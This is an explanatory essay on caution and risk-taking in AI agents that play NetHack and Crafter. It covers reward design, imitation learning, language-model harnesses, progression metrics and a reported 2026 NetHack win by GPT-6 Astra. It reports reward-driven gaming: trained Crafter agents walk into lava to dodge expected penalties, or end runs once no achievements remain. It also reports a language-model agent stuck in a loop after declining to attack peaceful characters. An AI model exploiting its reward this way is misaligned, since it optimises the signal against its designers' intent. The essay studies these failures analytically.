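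The 2020 results give a rough test of how the two rewards affect survival, and neither reward was clearly safer. Küttler and colleagues found that scout agents got about as deep as score agents while gaining less experience, and suggested that avoiding fights had made them less likely to die early. With the basic training method, however, the score agents lasted longer with three of the four heroes. The monk, for example, survived 932 turns on average when trained on score and 838 when trained on new tiles. When the researchers added a bonus for unfamiliar situations, the scout agents lasted longer with all four heroes.

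### Learning from recorded games

If trained agents struggle to discover careful play, they might learn it by copying careful players. In *Dungeons and Data*, Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues (2022) released recordings of about 1.5 million human games from a public server, including about 22,000 wins, and more than 100,000 games by AutoAscend.

The recordings show that AutoAscend played steadily. Its median run lasted 20,414 turns and scored 5,422 points, compared with 3,766 turns and 836 points for the human games. But the human mean was far higher, at 127,218 points to AutoAscend's 10,105, because a few experts had very high scores. Many people on the server had played only a few games. Among players who had ever got past a beginner's score, AutoAscend ranked in the top 15% by median and the top 33% by mean. It was better at avoiding bad runs than at producing great ones, which suited the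 contest it was built for, where the median score decided the result.

The researchers then trained some neural networks by having them play the game, some by having them copy AutoAscend's recorded moves, and some by both methods. Each agent that practised by playing did so for 1.5 billion steps. The table gives average scores.

| Training | Random heroes | Human monk only |
|---|---|---|
| Practice alone | 868 | 2,046 |
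| Copying AutoAscend alone | 554 | 1,058 |
| Practice and copying | 1,282 | 2,809 |

With random heroes, the copying agents scored about a twentieth of AutoAscend's average, and the best method reached about an eighth. One likely reason is that the copying agents make mistakes AutoAscend doesn't and soon get into situations it would have avoided, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do there. Much of AutoAscend's cautious play also depends on information it stores, such as when it last prayed, which is hard to infer from its key presses.

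The human recordings helped even less, because they show the screen but not the keys players pressed. An agent that had to guess the keys and copy them scored 5.4 points on average. An agent that combined this copying with practice scored 884 points, barely more than with practice alone, although its training was steadier.

Some agents that learned by practice alone improved in sudden jumps after long periods with no progress. *Dungeons and Data* links these jumps to agents discovering a single useful behaviour, such as praying when starving. An agent that starves without praying may not have discovered what prayer does.

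### Rewarding health, and the latest results

A more direct way to encourage care is to reward the agent for its hero's health. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues tried this in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025), with agents that trained for 30 billion steps on NetHack's score. They gave some agents an extra reward for gaining health and an equal penalty for losing it. This didn't help. The researchers think it discouraged the agents from fighting and exploring, which they needed to do to get a high score.

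Discounting helps explain why. Suppose a hero loses 10 health points in a fight and recovers them 50 steps later. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, the later gain counts for only about 6 points, so the agent treats the fight as a net loss of about 4 points even though the hero fully recovers.

Henaff and colleagues trained an agent to learn one skill for raising its score and another for raising its health. A controller, rewarded only for the score, chose which skill to use and for how long. Separating the two aims helped the agent outscore ordinary agents, and its score still seemed to be rising after about two weeks of training.

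A smaller test shows the benefit of separate skills more clearly. The hero was in a room with more zombies than it could fight at once, next to a temple that the zombies couldn't enter. The best plan was to fight, retreat to the temple to heal, and return. Healing took dozens of steps and earned no points. Ordinary agents stopped improving at about five kills, even when rewarded for health, while the agent with separate skills kept improving well beyond that.

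This comes close to learned prudence. The controller was not rewarded for health itself, so it learned to heal because healing led to more points later. The result also suggests that an agent may fail to retreat because it never learned that retreating helps, rather than because it is bold.

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models using the change in the game's score as the reward. The models had a library of 78 ready-made skills, including exploring, close combat and emergency escape. Each skill is a short program that enters the keystrokes and returns control to the model if something unexpected happens, such as the hero losing health.

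After the same number of training updates, the better of the two models averaged 675 points with the skills and 335 when it chose every key press itself. After first learning from a larger model's games, it reached 1,016 points and dungeon level 5.9. The researchers wrote the escape routine and decided when a skill should stop, so any caution in these runs came partly from them.

The depth is close to what the monk agent reached in 2020, although that agent trained for a billion steps and had no ready-made skills. AutoAscend still scored about ten times higher, averaging 10,105 points, and it had to play every type of hero.

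## Language models playing NetHack

The trained agents became careful only where their rewards favoured it, and AutoAscend was careful because its programmers wrote careful rules. A simpler option with a language-model player is to tell it to be careful. An early study found that this partly worked, although it replaced some of the danger from monsters with a danger of starving.

### Telling an agent to stay upstairs

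Jeurissen and colleagues built the NetPlay agent in 2024 around GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The model read a description of the level, the hero's condition and recent events, then picked from a list of ready-made skills, such as exploring the level or drinking a potion. A skill stopped early if a new monster came into view or the hero's health ran low, so that the model could reconsider.

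The researchers first ran the agent 20 times, telling it only to win the game. The most common failure was a timeout, which ended any run in which the model made ten decisions without the game clock advancing. Many of these timeouts happened because the agent refused to attack peaceful characters, such as shopkeepers. When a hero walks into one, the game prompts the player to confirm an attack. The agent declined, then tried to walk the same way again, and repeated this until the run ended. When the hero died, the usual causes were eating rotten corpses, fighting with low health, and facing too many monsters at once.

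The researchers then wrote a guide based on these failures and ran the agent 10 more times with it. They instructed the agent to stay on the first two dungeon levels until it reached experience level 8, much as AutoAscend does. They also told it to eat only freshly killed monsters, use altars to acquire items, and avoid getting stuck behind peaceful characters. For comparison, they ran AutoAscend and a simple hand-written program that used NetPlay's skills. Every run used the Valkyrie, a warrior class that most programs had done best with in the 2021 competition.

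| Average result | NetPlay, told to win | NetPlay, with the guide | Simple hand-written program | AutoAscend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Turns survived | 1,292 | 2,627 | 1,306 | 21,170 |
| Dungeon level | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Score | 285 | 405 | 250 | 11,342 |

The guided agent lasted about twice as long. It ate fresh kills, and it prayed when it was hungry or badly hurt. But it often starved, because the first levels didn't supply enough corpses to live on. Waiting for weak monsters kept the hero away from strong ones, but each turn of waiting used up food. The guide's rule to eat only fresh meat protected the hero from food poisoning but also reduced the food available.

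With so few runs, some of these differences may be luck. The paper labels its measures of spread as standard errors, but they must be standard deviations, because ten runs averaging a depth of 2 couldn't have a standard error as large as the paper gives. If so, the gain in survival is about two and a half times its standard error and is probably real, but the gain in score is only about 1.4 times its standard error and could easily be chance.

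The same figures show that play departed from the guide in at least one run. The guided runs averaged experience level 3.3, with so little spread that none can have passed experience level 6, so under the guide all of them should have stayed on the first two dungeon levels. Yet the average depth was exactly 2.0 and the runs varied, so at least one must have gone deeper. The hero may have fallen through a trap door, or the model may have ignored its instructions.

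It is also hard to say how much of the extra survival came from staying on the upper levels, because the guide changed several habits at once. Some of its advice, such as the warning about getting stuck, had nothing to do with danger. A fairer test of instructed caution would have changed only the rule about when to descend.

AutoAscend followed almost the same policy as the guided NetPlay agent and lasted eight times as long. It had better combat rules and tracked far more information, although it also had trouble with starvation. The guide could describe AutoAscend's plan to NetPlay in a few sentences, but it couldn't give NetPlay the skill needed to make the plan work.

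The simple program survived as long as the unguided model and scored nearly as much, which suggests that the model's own judgement of danger added little. The program fought any hostile monster nearby, tried a potion or a prayer if health fell below 60%, ate when hungry, and otherwise explored and went deeper into the dungeon.

Jeurissen and colleagues also tested NetPlay in small rooms. In one, the agent had to hit a statue with a wand. It succeeded in only one of five attempts, often because it stood on top of the statue and zapped itself. An observer might have mistaken this for recklessness, but the agent had misunderstood how to aim. When the researchers told it to stand next to the statue and zap towards it, it succeeded every time.

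In another test, the agent had to drink from a fountain, or drink a potion if there was no fountain. It drank the first potion it found without checking the other rooms. The researchers counted this as a success because those rooms held no fountain, but the agent didn't know that when it drank. A more careful player would have looked first, because a potion can be drunk only once.

### How progression scores a run

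Later studies needed a scale that could register small improvements by players who were nowhere near winning. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, introduced progression for this purpose. They worked it out as follows:

1. Take a large collection of recorded human games, and note the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level in each, and whether the player won.
2. For every dungeon level, find the share of players reaching it who went on to win. Do the same for every experience level.
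3. Set the starting point, level 1 on both scales, to 0, and set ascension to 100.
4. For an agent's run, look up the figure for its deepest dungeon level and the figure for its highest experience level, and keep the higher of the two.

In symbols, a run that reached dungeon level d and experience level x scores

progression = max(P(d), P(x))

where each P is the human chance of winning from that level. Suppose that 4% of people who reached some dungeon level went on to win, and 2% of those who reached some experience level did. A run that reached both would score 4%.

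The percentage therefore reflects human players' prospects and can badly overstate the agent's. A person who reaches the tenth dungeon level has often spent hours building a strong hero. A language model that rushes there with a beginner's hero gets the same credit, even if the hero dies on the next turn. A model that stays on the upper levels fighting weak monsters can also score through its hero's experience level. Only the higher of the depth and experience figures counts, so neither model gains anything by improving its lower one.

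At the bottom of the scale, progression mostly shows whether the hero left the first dungeon level or gained an experience level. Paglieri and colleagues tested each model on five NetHack runs. GPT-4o, given pictures as well as text, averaged 0.37% with a standard error of 0.37. The two figures can be equal only if one run scored about 1.85% and the other four scored zero, which means four heroes did neither. The first step above zero is probably so large because about 1.5% of all the human games ended in a win, so even reaching the second level scores roughly that much.

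The best single run in the study, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached dungeon level 3 and experience level 4, for a score of about 2.4% by the same arithmetic. The best average was 1.57%, by o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. These differences are too small to show much about caution, but they help in interpreting the later percentages.

### Stating a danger and walking into it

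Some models lost their heroes to dangers they could describe, which Paglieri and colleagues call a "knowing-doing" gap. Heroes often left the dungeon by the staircase on the first level, which ends the game at once, though the same models correctly said what would happen when asked in a separate conversation. Models also ate rotten food after correctly saying that it could kill.

To examine it, they asked seven models five questions about common beginners' mistakes. They graded whether each model recognised the mistake as something to avoid, and whether it then avoided it in play. The table counts the results for the three mistakes that every model had a chance to make. (Some answers that count as recognition may have earned only partial credit.)

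| Mistake | Recognised it when asked | Made it in play | Recognised it and made it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating rotten food | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 |
| Eating too much | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 |
| Leaving the dungeon from level 1 | 3 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 |

Rotten food shows the gap between knowledge and action most clearly, since all the models knew not to eat it and most did anyway. The evidence from early exits is more mixed. Six models left the dungeon, but four of them had also answered the question about leaving incorrectly, so ignorance is enough to explain their exits. Only GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model knew that leaving was a mistake and left anyway.

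Overeating shows almost the reverse pattern. The two models that overate were among the three that failed to identify overeating as a mistake when asked. Ignorance doesn't fully explain these deaths, because the researchers say that models died this way even after the instructions had advised against it. The third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, never overate, perhaps because it never had enough food.

The gap has simpler explanations than indifference to death. A question about rotten food mentions the danger, but in the game the model sees a corpse and has to remember how long ago the monster died to judge whether the meat is safe. The harness showed the models only their last 16 observations, so the death may already have dropped out of view. The list of commands described "up" as going up a staircase but didn't mention that on level 1 this means giving up the run. A model could know both facts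 and still fail to connect them at the right moment.

If that is what happened, the models understood the danger in general but failed to recognise particular cases of it. In terms of the break-even formula, they would have failed to estimate the probability of death at all, rather than knowingly accepted a high one for a small gain. More reasoning before each move should then help. o1-preview's lead over the other models fits this, but it is weak evidence because each model had only five runs.

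A model that placed no value on survival would go on eating rotten food even after identifying it as rotten in its output. A tester could check for this by stopping the game just before a fatal meal, asking the model to list the risks of its next move, and then letting it choose again. If the model then decides not to eat, it had overlooked the danger. If it eats anyway, it is more likely to be accepting the risk.

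### Food, depth and the January 2026 tests

By early 2026 the models had improved enough that their playing habits visibly differed. The developer Kenny built a new harness and described the results in a January post, *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* The models still struggled, and none won.

Most of the models that Kenny tried rushed down the stairs and ignored food until the hero was hungry. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gathered food in advance and made a note of a room to avoid.

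These observations are better evidence of prudence than a progression figure. Stocking food takes a few turns now and helps only if the hero is still alive a thousand turns later, so a player who does it is acting as though the run will last. Marking a dangerous room is evidence of prudence for the same reason. It also removes one of the explanations for the knowing-doing gap, because a player with a written warning doesn't have to recognise the danger each time. But these are a developer's notes on how the models played, and they don't show how often GPT-5.2 took such precautions or whether the precautions extended its runs.

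The models that rushed downward may have been playing sensibly for the wrong goal. BALROG instructs the model to "get as far as possible in the game" and advises it to look for the stairs down. Since the progression score deducts nothing for death, a model whose hero is likely to die soon anyway does better to run for the next staircase than to collect food the hero probably won't live to eat.

A player who expects to last 500 turns can therefore ignore food, while one who hopes to win needs enough for tens of thousands. GPT-5.2's habit could reflect a greater concern for survival, a better idea of how long NetHack takes, or more confidence in its chances. Telling models to win, with no credit for reaching deeper levels, would help separate these explanations by removing the reason to rush. A model that still ignored food would then be either careless or poor at planning.

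### Whether better controls change risk-taking

A model that has to press every key spends much of its effort walking across rooms. In their September 2026 study, Cupiał and colleagues asked how much this holds language models back. Besides training the two small models described earlier, they tested 14 models that had no training on the game. Each model played with single keystrokes, with the library of 78 ready-made skills, or with both.

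Progression averaged 0.69% when models chose every keystroke and 1.98% when they used skills. GPT-5, the strongest model in the comparison, improved from 1.78% to 4.64%. It reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of its 32 runs with skills and in one run (3%) with keystrokes.

The researchers' tests in MiniHack, a tool for building small NetHack-style levels, suggest that GPT-5 went deeper because it had stopped getting lost, rather than because it had become bolder. Three of the tasks asked the model to find a staircase through a set of rooms and corridors, with little to threaten the hero. GPT-5 succeeded almost every time with skills and much less often with keystrokes. Since these tasks required little courage, the gains must come from competence, and the same gains would take a hero deeper in the full game.

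The skills also stopped when the hero lost health or a new enemy came within reach. These interruptions mainly restored the chance to reconsider, which a model choosing single keystrokes already has after every step. Without them, a model that chose to explore could have kept walking through a fight without deciding to.

Better controls can make careful play easier without making the model more cautious. The library includes skills for healing, praying, retreating to a narrow passage and resting until the hero is fully healthy. With keystrokes, a long rest takes many separate decisions. The harness kept only the last five exchanges in context, so a model resting one key at a time could lose the record of why it had started. With the skill, the model has to choose to rest only once, so it may rest more often even if its preference for survival is unchanged.

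Missing controls can also prevent a sensible sacrifice. In one reported run, GPT-5 was in a vault whose guard wanted it to drop its gold before leaving. Gold counts towards the NetHack score, but quarrelling with the guard could get the hero killed. The library had no skill for dropping gold, and GPT-5 tried several others without success. In this run it could also use single keystrokes, and it eventually used them to drop the gold and walked out. With skills alone, it would have kept the gold and looked stubborn or greedy, even though its priorities were the same.

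In another run, GPT-5 recovered a limited resource. The skill for fighting at a distance returned without doing anything, so the model threw a javelin using keystrokes, then used a skill to pick its weapons up again. Collecting javelins after a fight keeps them available for later ones, but it is also routine good play, and the model may have copied it from advice in its training text.

Harder MiniHack tasks required the model to save something for later. In one, the hero finds an item at the start, has to fight a crowd of monsters in a narrow corridor, and then needs the item to cross a river of lava. GPT-5's reported success rate was higher with skills here too, though still well below its rate on the corridor tasks. In the hardest task, the hero must first get through a large maze and will starve if it explores for too long. GPT-5 never completed this task with keystrokes, but did so 25%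 of the time with skills. Skills made movement faster, which left less time for hunger to build up, so they reduced the danger without changing how the model weighed it.

On balance, the study shows that the controls made a large difference to the model's competence, but gives little reason to think they changed its willingness to take risks. Comparing the hero's health each time it went downstairs would be more informative. If GPT-5 descended with half its health under one set of controls and nearly all of it under the other, the controls would have affected its caution, or at least its ability to play cautiously. Average depth doesn't measure this, because a hero takes the same number of staircases to reach level 4 whether or not it rests before each one.

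Cupiał and colleagues conclude that even the best of these players remained far from solving the game, and they list long-term resource management among the remaining weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra had won NetHack by the end of the same month.

### The first recorded win

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026, in its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Kenny, who set up the attempts, believes this is the first recorded ascension by a language model. Hardfought, the public NetHack server that hosted the game, kept a record of it.

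NetPlay's guided agent lasted 2,627 turns on average and often starved. GPT-6 Astra kept its hero fed for about 37,000 turns, roughly fourteen times as long. A player might survive a few dangerous fights by luck, but it can't avoid hunger for that long without a steady supply of food.

The hero was a dwarven Valkyrie, which made the task easier. Valkyries are strong fighters from the start, and most inhabitants of the Gnomish Mines, an early side branch of the dungeon, are peaceful towards dwarves. If the player chose this character, that was a sensible precaution. But the hero could also survive mistakes that would have killed a tourist or a wizard, so the same level of care would produce a longer run than it would with a weaker character.

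GPT-6 Astra wrote the whole harness, and Kenny didn't read any of the code. In January, Kenny had expected that a win would need a carefully hand-built harness. The harness let the model send actions in batches without blindly holding down a key, gave tedious jobs to helper programs, and kept the model's memory in files, which can also carry lessons from one attempt to the next.

This makes it easier to tell where any caution in the play came from. AutoAscend's programmers decided when its hero should retreat, and Cupiał and colleagues wrote the escape routine that their models could call. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote any such rules in its harness. It may have learned the idea from human players' advice, but nobody added the rules for it in this game.

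The model also had access to NetHack's source code. For most players, part of the risk in NetHack comes from not knowing the rules, such as what an unfamiliar monster can do or how soon it is safe to pray again. The source code specifies many of these rules exactly. A player who looks up the conditions for a successful prayer can pray only at the right times, without being any more or less willing to gamble.

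Looking up a rule before risking the hero can still be prudent, since it takes little effort and may prevent an irreversible mistake. Earlier models often failed to use even the knowledge they already had. GPT-6 Astra had to apply what it knew throughout a very long game, which it could hardly have done if it had kept making the kind of error that Paglieri and colleagues saw in 2024. It was clearly at least somewhat better than the earlier models at acting on what it knew.

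The win is weaker evidence of how reliably the model plays. A player with only a 10% chance of winning each run would win at least once in three attempts about 27% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's chance was probably higher, since its first attempt also came close, but three runs are consistent with a wide range of win rates. They also can't show whether the model was more cautious than its predecessors or just much stronger.

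GPT-6 Astra's win was briefly the only success. In November 2026, Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis reported that they had also reached ascension.

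## Crafter: health rewards, death penalties and achievements

NetHack's score gave agents a reason to linger, because they could keep killing weak monsters for points. Crafter removes this incentive by rewarding each achievement only once per run. But an agent that has collected most of the available reward loses little by dying, and two research teams found that their trained agents then ended their runs early.

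### How the game rewards survival

Each run of Hafner's game Crafter takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares. The player sees only the 9 by 7 squares around the character and chooses one of 17 actions at each step, such as moving, sleeping, placing a stone or making a tool. The character has up to 9 health points. It loses them when its food, water or rest runs out, and slowly recovers them while it isn't hungry, thirsty or tired.

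The most valuable materials are in dangerous places. Ores are in the mountains, where skeletons in the caves shoot arrows and stepping into lava is fatal. Grassland has cows to eat but also zombies. More zombies appear at night, when the player's view shrinks and becomes noisy. A careful player therefore finds or builds a shelter before sleeping.

Many of the 22 achievements depend on earlier ones. The character needs wood to build a table, a table to make a wooden pickaxe, and that pickaxe to mine stone. The chain continues up to an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamonds. Eating a ripe plant is also difficult, because the character must plant a sapling and protect it for hundreds of steps. A run ends when the character dies or after 10,000 steps.

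Besides the point for each new achievement, the agent receives 0.1 points for every health point its character gains and loses 0.1 for every one it loses. Over a whole run, these health rewards add up to a tenth of the character's overall change in health. If the character starts with 9 health points and dies by running out of health, the agent therefore loses 0.9 points in total, however often the character was hurt and healed. Hafner counted on this loss to discourage dying, but it is smaller than the reward for a single achievement.

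### What the Crafter score measures

Researchers usually compare agents by their Crafter score, which combines the success rates for all 22 achievements:

S = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ is the percentage of runs in which the agent unlocks achievement i. The formula adds 1 to each percentage, takes the geometric mean of the results, and then subtracts 1.

Suppose two agents both average 11 of the 22 achievements per run. The first unlocks the same 11 in every run and never unlocks the others. Half of the terms in its geometric mean are 101 and half are 1, so its score is √101 − 1, or about 9. The second unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half its runs, so all its terms are 51 and it scores 50.

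The score therefore rewards breadth, and especially the first few successes at a hard task. Collecting a diamond in 1% of runs instead of none raises S + 1 by about 3.2%, while collecting wood in 95% of runs instead of 90% raises it by only about 0.2%. Hafner chose this formula because an agent could otherwise score well by mastering easy tasks and ignoring hard ones.

The scoring also makes it worthwhile to take gambles that will probably kill the agent. An agent that always unlocks everything except the diamond scores about 81. If, after unlocking the other 21 achievements, it enters a cave where it has a 5% chance of getting the diamond and otherwise dies, its score rises to about 88, even though it dies in at least 95% of its runs. The agent keeps credit for everything it unlocked before dying, so survival affects the score only if it leads to further achievements.

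Even the achievement for waking up after sleep is weak evidence of safety. Hafner compared agents with five expert players, who recorded 100 runs in total. The table compares the experts' success rates with those of a random agent and the agent that Naderi and colleagues tested after 10 billion training steps.

| Achievement | Random actions | Human experts | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wake up | 93.6% | 73.0% | 91.5% |
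| Make an iron pickaxe | 0.0% | 26.0% | 96.6% |
| Collect a diamond | 0.0% | 12.0% | 30.5% |
| Eat a ripe plant | 0.0% | 8.0% | 20.3% |

The random player had no plan for surviving the night, but it woke up in more of its runs than the experts did, presumably because it often chose the sleep action at random.

The human experts scored 50.5, while the best of Hafner's trained agents scored 10 after a million steps. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reported the first agent to beat the experts within 10 million steps, with a score of 58.1. Naderi and colleagues trained their agent for far longer, and its success rates work out to a score of about 87, even though it usually ended its runs by walking into lava.

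### Walking into lava

Naderi and colleagues tested the agent in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter, and it entered lava in 69.0% of 10,000 runs. Lava in this version ends the run without taking away health points, so the agent did not lose even the 0.9 points of reward that it would have lost by starving or dying in a fight.

Just before these deaths, the agent's value function usually predicted that continuing would bring a net loss. In 99.2% of cases the character had two points or fewer of food, water or energy, so it would soon start losing health unless it found more. But in 57.2% of cases it was still at full health. The agent often gave up a healthy character to avoid the small penalties it expected next.

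This agent often stopped earlier than might seem reasonable, while it still had something left to achieve. It entered lava in 78.0% of the runs in which it had collected a diamond and in 64.2% of the others. Since it collected a diamond in only 35.0% of its runs, about six in ten of the lava deaths happened with that achievement still available.

Discounting helps explain this. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, a diamond 300 steps away is worth only about 0.05 points now, even if the agent is certain to reach it. Losing one health point on the next step subtracts twice as much. The agent could therefore prefer to die even though living on might have earned it an extra point.

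The 2-point death penalty that stopped these walks into lava also produced an agent much better at collecting diamonds and eating ripe plants. Naderi and colleagues trained only one agent this way, but a larger experiment had a similar result.

### Training with and without a death penalty

*CrafterDojo* used the same fast version of the game and a much larger penalty. Park and colleagues trained expert agents for 10 billion steps each, some with a 10-point deduction for each death and some without. The agents with the penalty lived longer and got higher Crafter scores.

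The researchers also trained neural networks to copy the experts' play from screen images, and tested each network over 100 runs. The networks all learned from similar amounts of recorded play, so the comparison shows how the experts' rewards affected the behaviour the networks learned.

| Reward used to train the expert | Copy's Crafter score | Copy's average run, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter's own reward | 77.68 | 323.9 |
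| The same, with a death penalty of 10 | 97.81 | 7,190.7 |
| The same, with the penalty and a reward for gathering items | 94.16 | 5,397.6 |

With the death penalty alone, the copy's runs were about 22 times as long as without it, and its score was about 20 points higher. Park and colleagues explain that the expert without a penalty ended its run early once it could unlock no more achievements. It probably ended many runs before that point. An agent would score 100 if it unlocked every achievement in every run, and 77.68 if it always unlocked 20 achievements and unlocked each of the other two in about 5.5% of its runs. Some of the shortfall may come from imperfect copying, but Park and colleagues also say that longer survival helped the expert itself find diamonds and wait for crops to ripen.

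The penalty gives an agent a reason to postpone death even when no achievements remain, because discounting also shrinks future penalties. At a discount factor of 0.99, dying now subtracts the full 10 points, while dying 200 steps from now subtracts about 1.3 after discounting. Reaching the 10,000-step limit alive avoids the penalty. The expert agents, which were trained with the penalty, survived to the limit in 13,800 of their 20,000 recorded runs. The agent trained without the penalty in the other study hardly ever lasted that long.

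A penalty this large could have made the expert too cautious to enter the caves. By the break-even formula, an agent with nothing else to gain should not attempt a 1-point achievement if the risk of death is above 9.1%. The high scores suggest that the experts found ways to get the hardest achievements at acceptable risk. Unlike the health reward that failed to help Henaff and colleagues' NetHack agents, a death penalty does not directly punish injuries the character recovers from, so an agent can still fight.

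The reward for gathering made the copy's runs shorter. The agent received 0.1 points for each item gained, so death should have been a greater loss because it ended the chance to earn more. But the agent had to go out to collect materials, which exposes the character to more danger than waiting in a shelter. The copy of this expert remade tools it had already made about 40 times per run, compared with about 8 for the copy of the expert trained with the death penalty alone.

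The survival expert needed skill as well as a death penalty to survive for long. Park and colleagues also had networks copy the expert at earlier points in its training, when it had less practice. The copy of the expert after 500 million training steps survived for an average of 436 steps, compared with 5,527 after a billion training steps and 7,191 after 10 billion. These longer runs could be mistaken for greater caution, but the expert's penalty for dying never changed.

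### Shelters, blocked arrows and long waits

The experts in *CrafterDojo* also developed habits that earn no achievement of their own. When energy was low, one expert built a shelter on the water and slept there, away from the zombies that roam the grass. It dodged arrows and placed stones to block them. It waited beside a stone that shielded it from a skeleton, and it crossed lakes by laying down stones and then removing them to leave a path.

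Hafner had seen similar behaviour in DreamerV2, an agent trained for 50 million steps on Crafter's own reward. It slept in caves, or dug its own and sealed the entrances with stones. It blocked arrows and dug through walls to attack skeletons from the side. It sometimes grew many saplings at once and defended them from monsters, which gave it a steady supply of food. This agent had no separate death penalty, so health rewards and the chance to unlock more achievements by staying alive can be enough to teach an agent to protect its character.

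The shelters are the most likely examples of prudence. Building one takes time and stones before anything has attacked, and helps only if a threat comes later. But the agent earns a point the first time it wakes up, so it may build the first shelter in a run partly to win that achievement. Later shelters are stronger evidence, because the agent earns no point for waking up again.

Blocking an arrow with a stone is weaker evidence of caution. The danger is immediate and the agent gives up little by using a stone, so a reckless player who wanted to keep fighting would do it too. Blocking mainly shows skill in using the stone. Attacking a skeleton from the side is closer to prudence, because the agent still seeks the reward for winning but first finds a safer way to get it.

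Growing a stock of plants can also be prudent, for the same reason as gathering food early in NetHack. As with the shelters, eating the first ripe plant earns a point, but eating the rest only restores food.

Waiting is the hardest behavior to interpret. Nearly half of the idle steps recorded in *CrafterDojo* were sleep. Park and colleagues tried to separate deliberate waiting from idleness by removing the sleeping steps and any pause shorter than 20 steps. The share of idle steps that remained implies that long pauses while awake made up only about 1.5% of all play. Some of these pauses clearly kept the character out of danger, as when it waited behind the stone.

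An agent that has unlocked every achievement gains nothing by going out, so with a death penalty it should stay in a safe place whenever it can. This is prudent by the definition used here, but very easy. Waiting out the night with a diamond still to collect would be better evidence of prudence, because the agent would be delaying a reward to collect it more safely. Comparing the agent's sheltering and waiting before and after its last achievement would show how much of its caution came from having nothing left to gain.

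### Craftax: a longer and more dangerous game

Trained agents soon came close to the highest possible reward in Crafter. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) rewrote the game as Craftax-Classic, which runs up to 250 times as fast. In under an hour, an agent could train for a billion steps using PPO, a standard learning method, and average 90% of the maximum 22 points. This is nearly 20 achievements per run, which an agent can reach without collecting a diamond or eating a ripe plant.

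The researchers therefore built Craftax, which combines Crafter with a dungeon inspired by NetHack. It has 67 achievements, including defeating a final boss on dungeon level 8, and a run can last 100,000 steps. In September 2026, Cornelisse reported an agent that earned 162 points, or 71% of the maximum, after 20 billion steps of training. It made armour, learned to cast fireballs and fought its way down to level 6, the fire realm.

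This is a strong result for an agent that started with no knowledge of the game. Cornelisse also tested an untrained network in 1,000 runs of up to 10,000 steps. It unlocked only 14 of the 67 achievements and entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of its runs.

The score of 71% is weaker evidence about caution. An agent could fall short of the maximum because it died on level 6, never learned a skill needed later, or ran out of time. To distinguish these causes, a researcher would need to know how many runs ended on each level, what killed the character, and whether it was already weak when it descended to that level.

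Cornelisse attributes the game's difficulty to the agent having to balance progress against survival and work out which of its many earlier actions led to a reward. Armour illustrates both problems, because gathering the materials exposes the character to monsters on the surface, but the armour makes fights in the dungeon much easier to survive.

Suppose that making armour takes 300 steps and carries a 5% risk of death, but raises the chance of surviving the next dungeon level from 50% to 80%. A character that makes the armour first has a 76% chance of surviving both the preparation and the dungeon level, compared with 50% if it goes straight down. Making the armour is therefore more prudent, although someone who watched only the play on the surface might think it the bolder choice, because it adds danger there.

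An agent that discounts the future heavily may still fail to prepare. At a discount factor of 0.999, a reward delayed by 300 steps keeps about 74% of its value. After accounting for both the delay and the risk of death, rewards in the dungeon keep about 56% of their value if the character makes armour first and 50% if it goes straight down, so making armour is still worthwhile. At 0.99, the delay leaves only about 5% of the value, so the agent should go straight down, even though it is then more likely to die.

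### Language models playing Crafter

Much less advice exists for Crafter than for NetHack or Minecraft, so language models have had fewer chances to learn its dangers from other players. SPRING, an early language-model player, used the text of Hafner's research paper as its manual. *AgentKit* (2024), another study of language models in Crafter, points out that the paper leaves out many crucial details of the game because Hafner never meant it as a guide for players. *AgentKit* argues that a person starting with those instructions could hardly complete the game without trial and error. A model starting with the same instructions may die from a danger they don't mention.

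Park and colleagues tested SPRING with a newer model, Qwen3.5-27B, which chose each action. It started with nothing and had 300 steps to make an iron pickaxe or an iron sword, or 500 steps to collect a diamond. It failed all 100 attempts at each task. In another setup, the same model planned the steps and a trained network that could follow short instructions chose the actions. This combination made the pickaxe in 22% of runs and the sword in 41%, and collected the diamond in 7%.

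The trained network accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers replaced the model's plans with a hand-written planner, the trained network made the pickaxe in 44% of runs, while SPRING following the same planner made it in 5%. SPRING therefore had trouble carrying out even a suitable plan, which would keep its success rate low however cautiously it played.

The time limits also left little time for cautious play. The trained expert took a median of 712 steps to get a diamond, so it would usually fail under a 500-step limit. A player with so little time has less reason to build a shelter or grow food. One of the study's prompts also included an instruction to maximise survival time, but success depended only on obtaining the item, so a model that followed the instruction by staying safe would have failed.

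More thinking before each action does not always help. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 100 Crafter worlds. They told it never to write a plan, to write one before every action, or to write one at longer intervals. It made the most progress when it planned occasionally. The researchers suggest that frequent replanning can make an agent switch between goals or retrace its steps. This casts some doubt on the idea that language models would make fewer mistakes in NetHack if they reasoned before each move, although the Crafter result measures progress rather than deaths.

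The same researchers trained a smaller Llama model, first on recorded games by the larger one and then by reinforcement learning in Crafter. It learned to decide when to plan, and reached difficult achievements more consistently than a similar model trained without plans. When people wrote the plans, it went further than it could alone and collected diamonds. The model could evidently act well enough to reach the end of the achievement tree, but it needed help deciding what to do. Someone who saw it fail alone might mistake its weak planning for carelessness.

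In *Better, Faster, Stronger*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied players that could learn from earlier runs. GPT-5.4-mini played 200 practice runs, each ending at death or after 2,000 actions. Depending on the method, the model kept no lessons, received updated written advice, or built a library of small programs that each carried out several actions at once. Another copy of the model revised the advice or programs between batches of runs.

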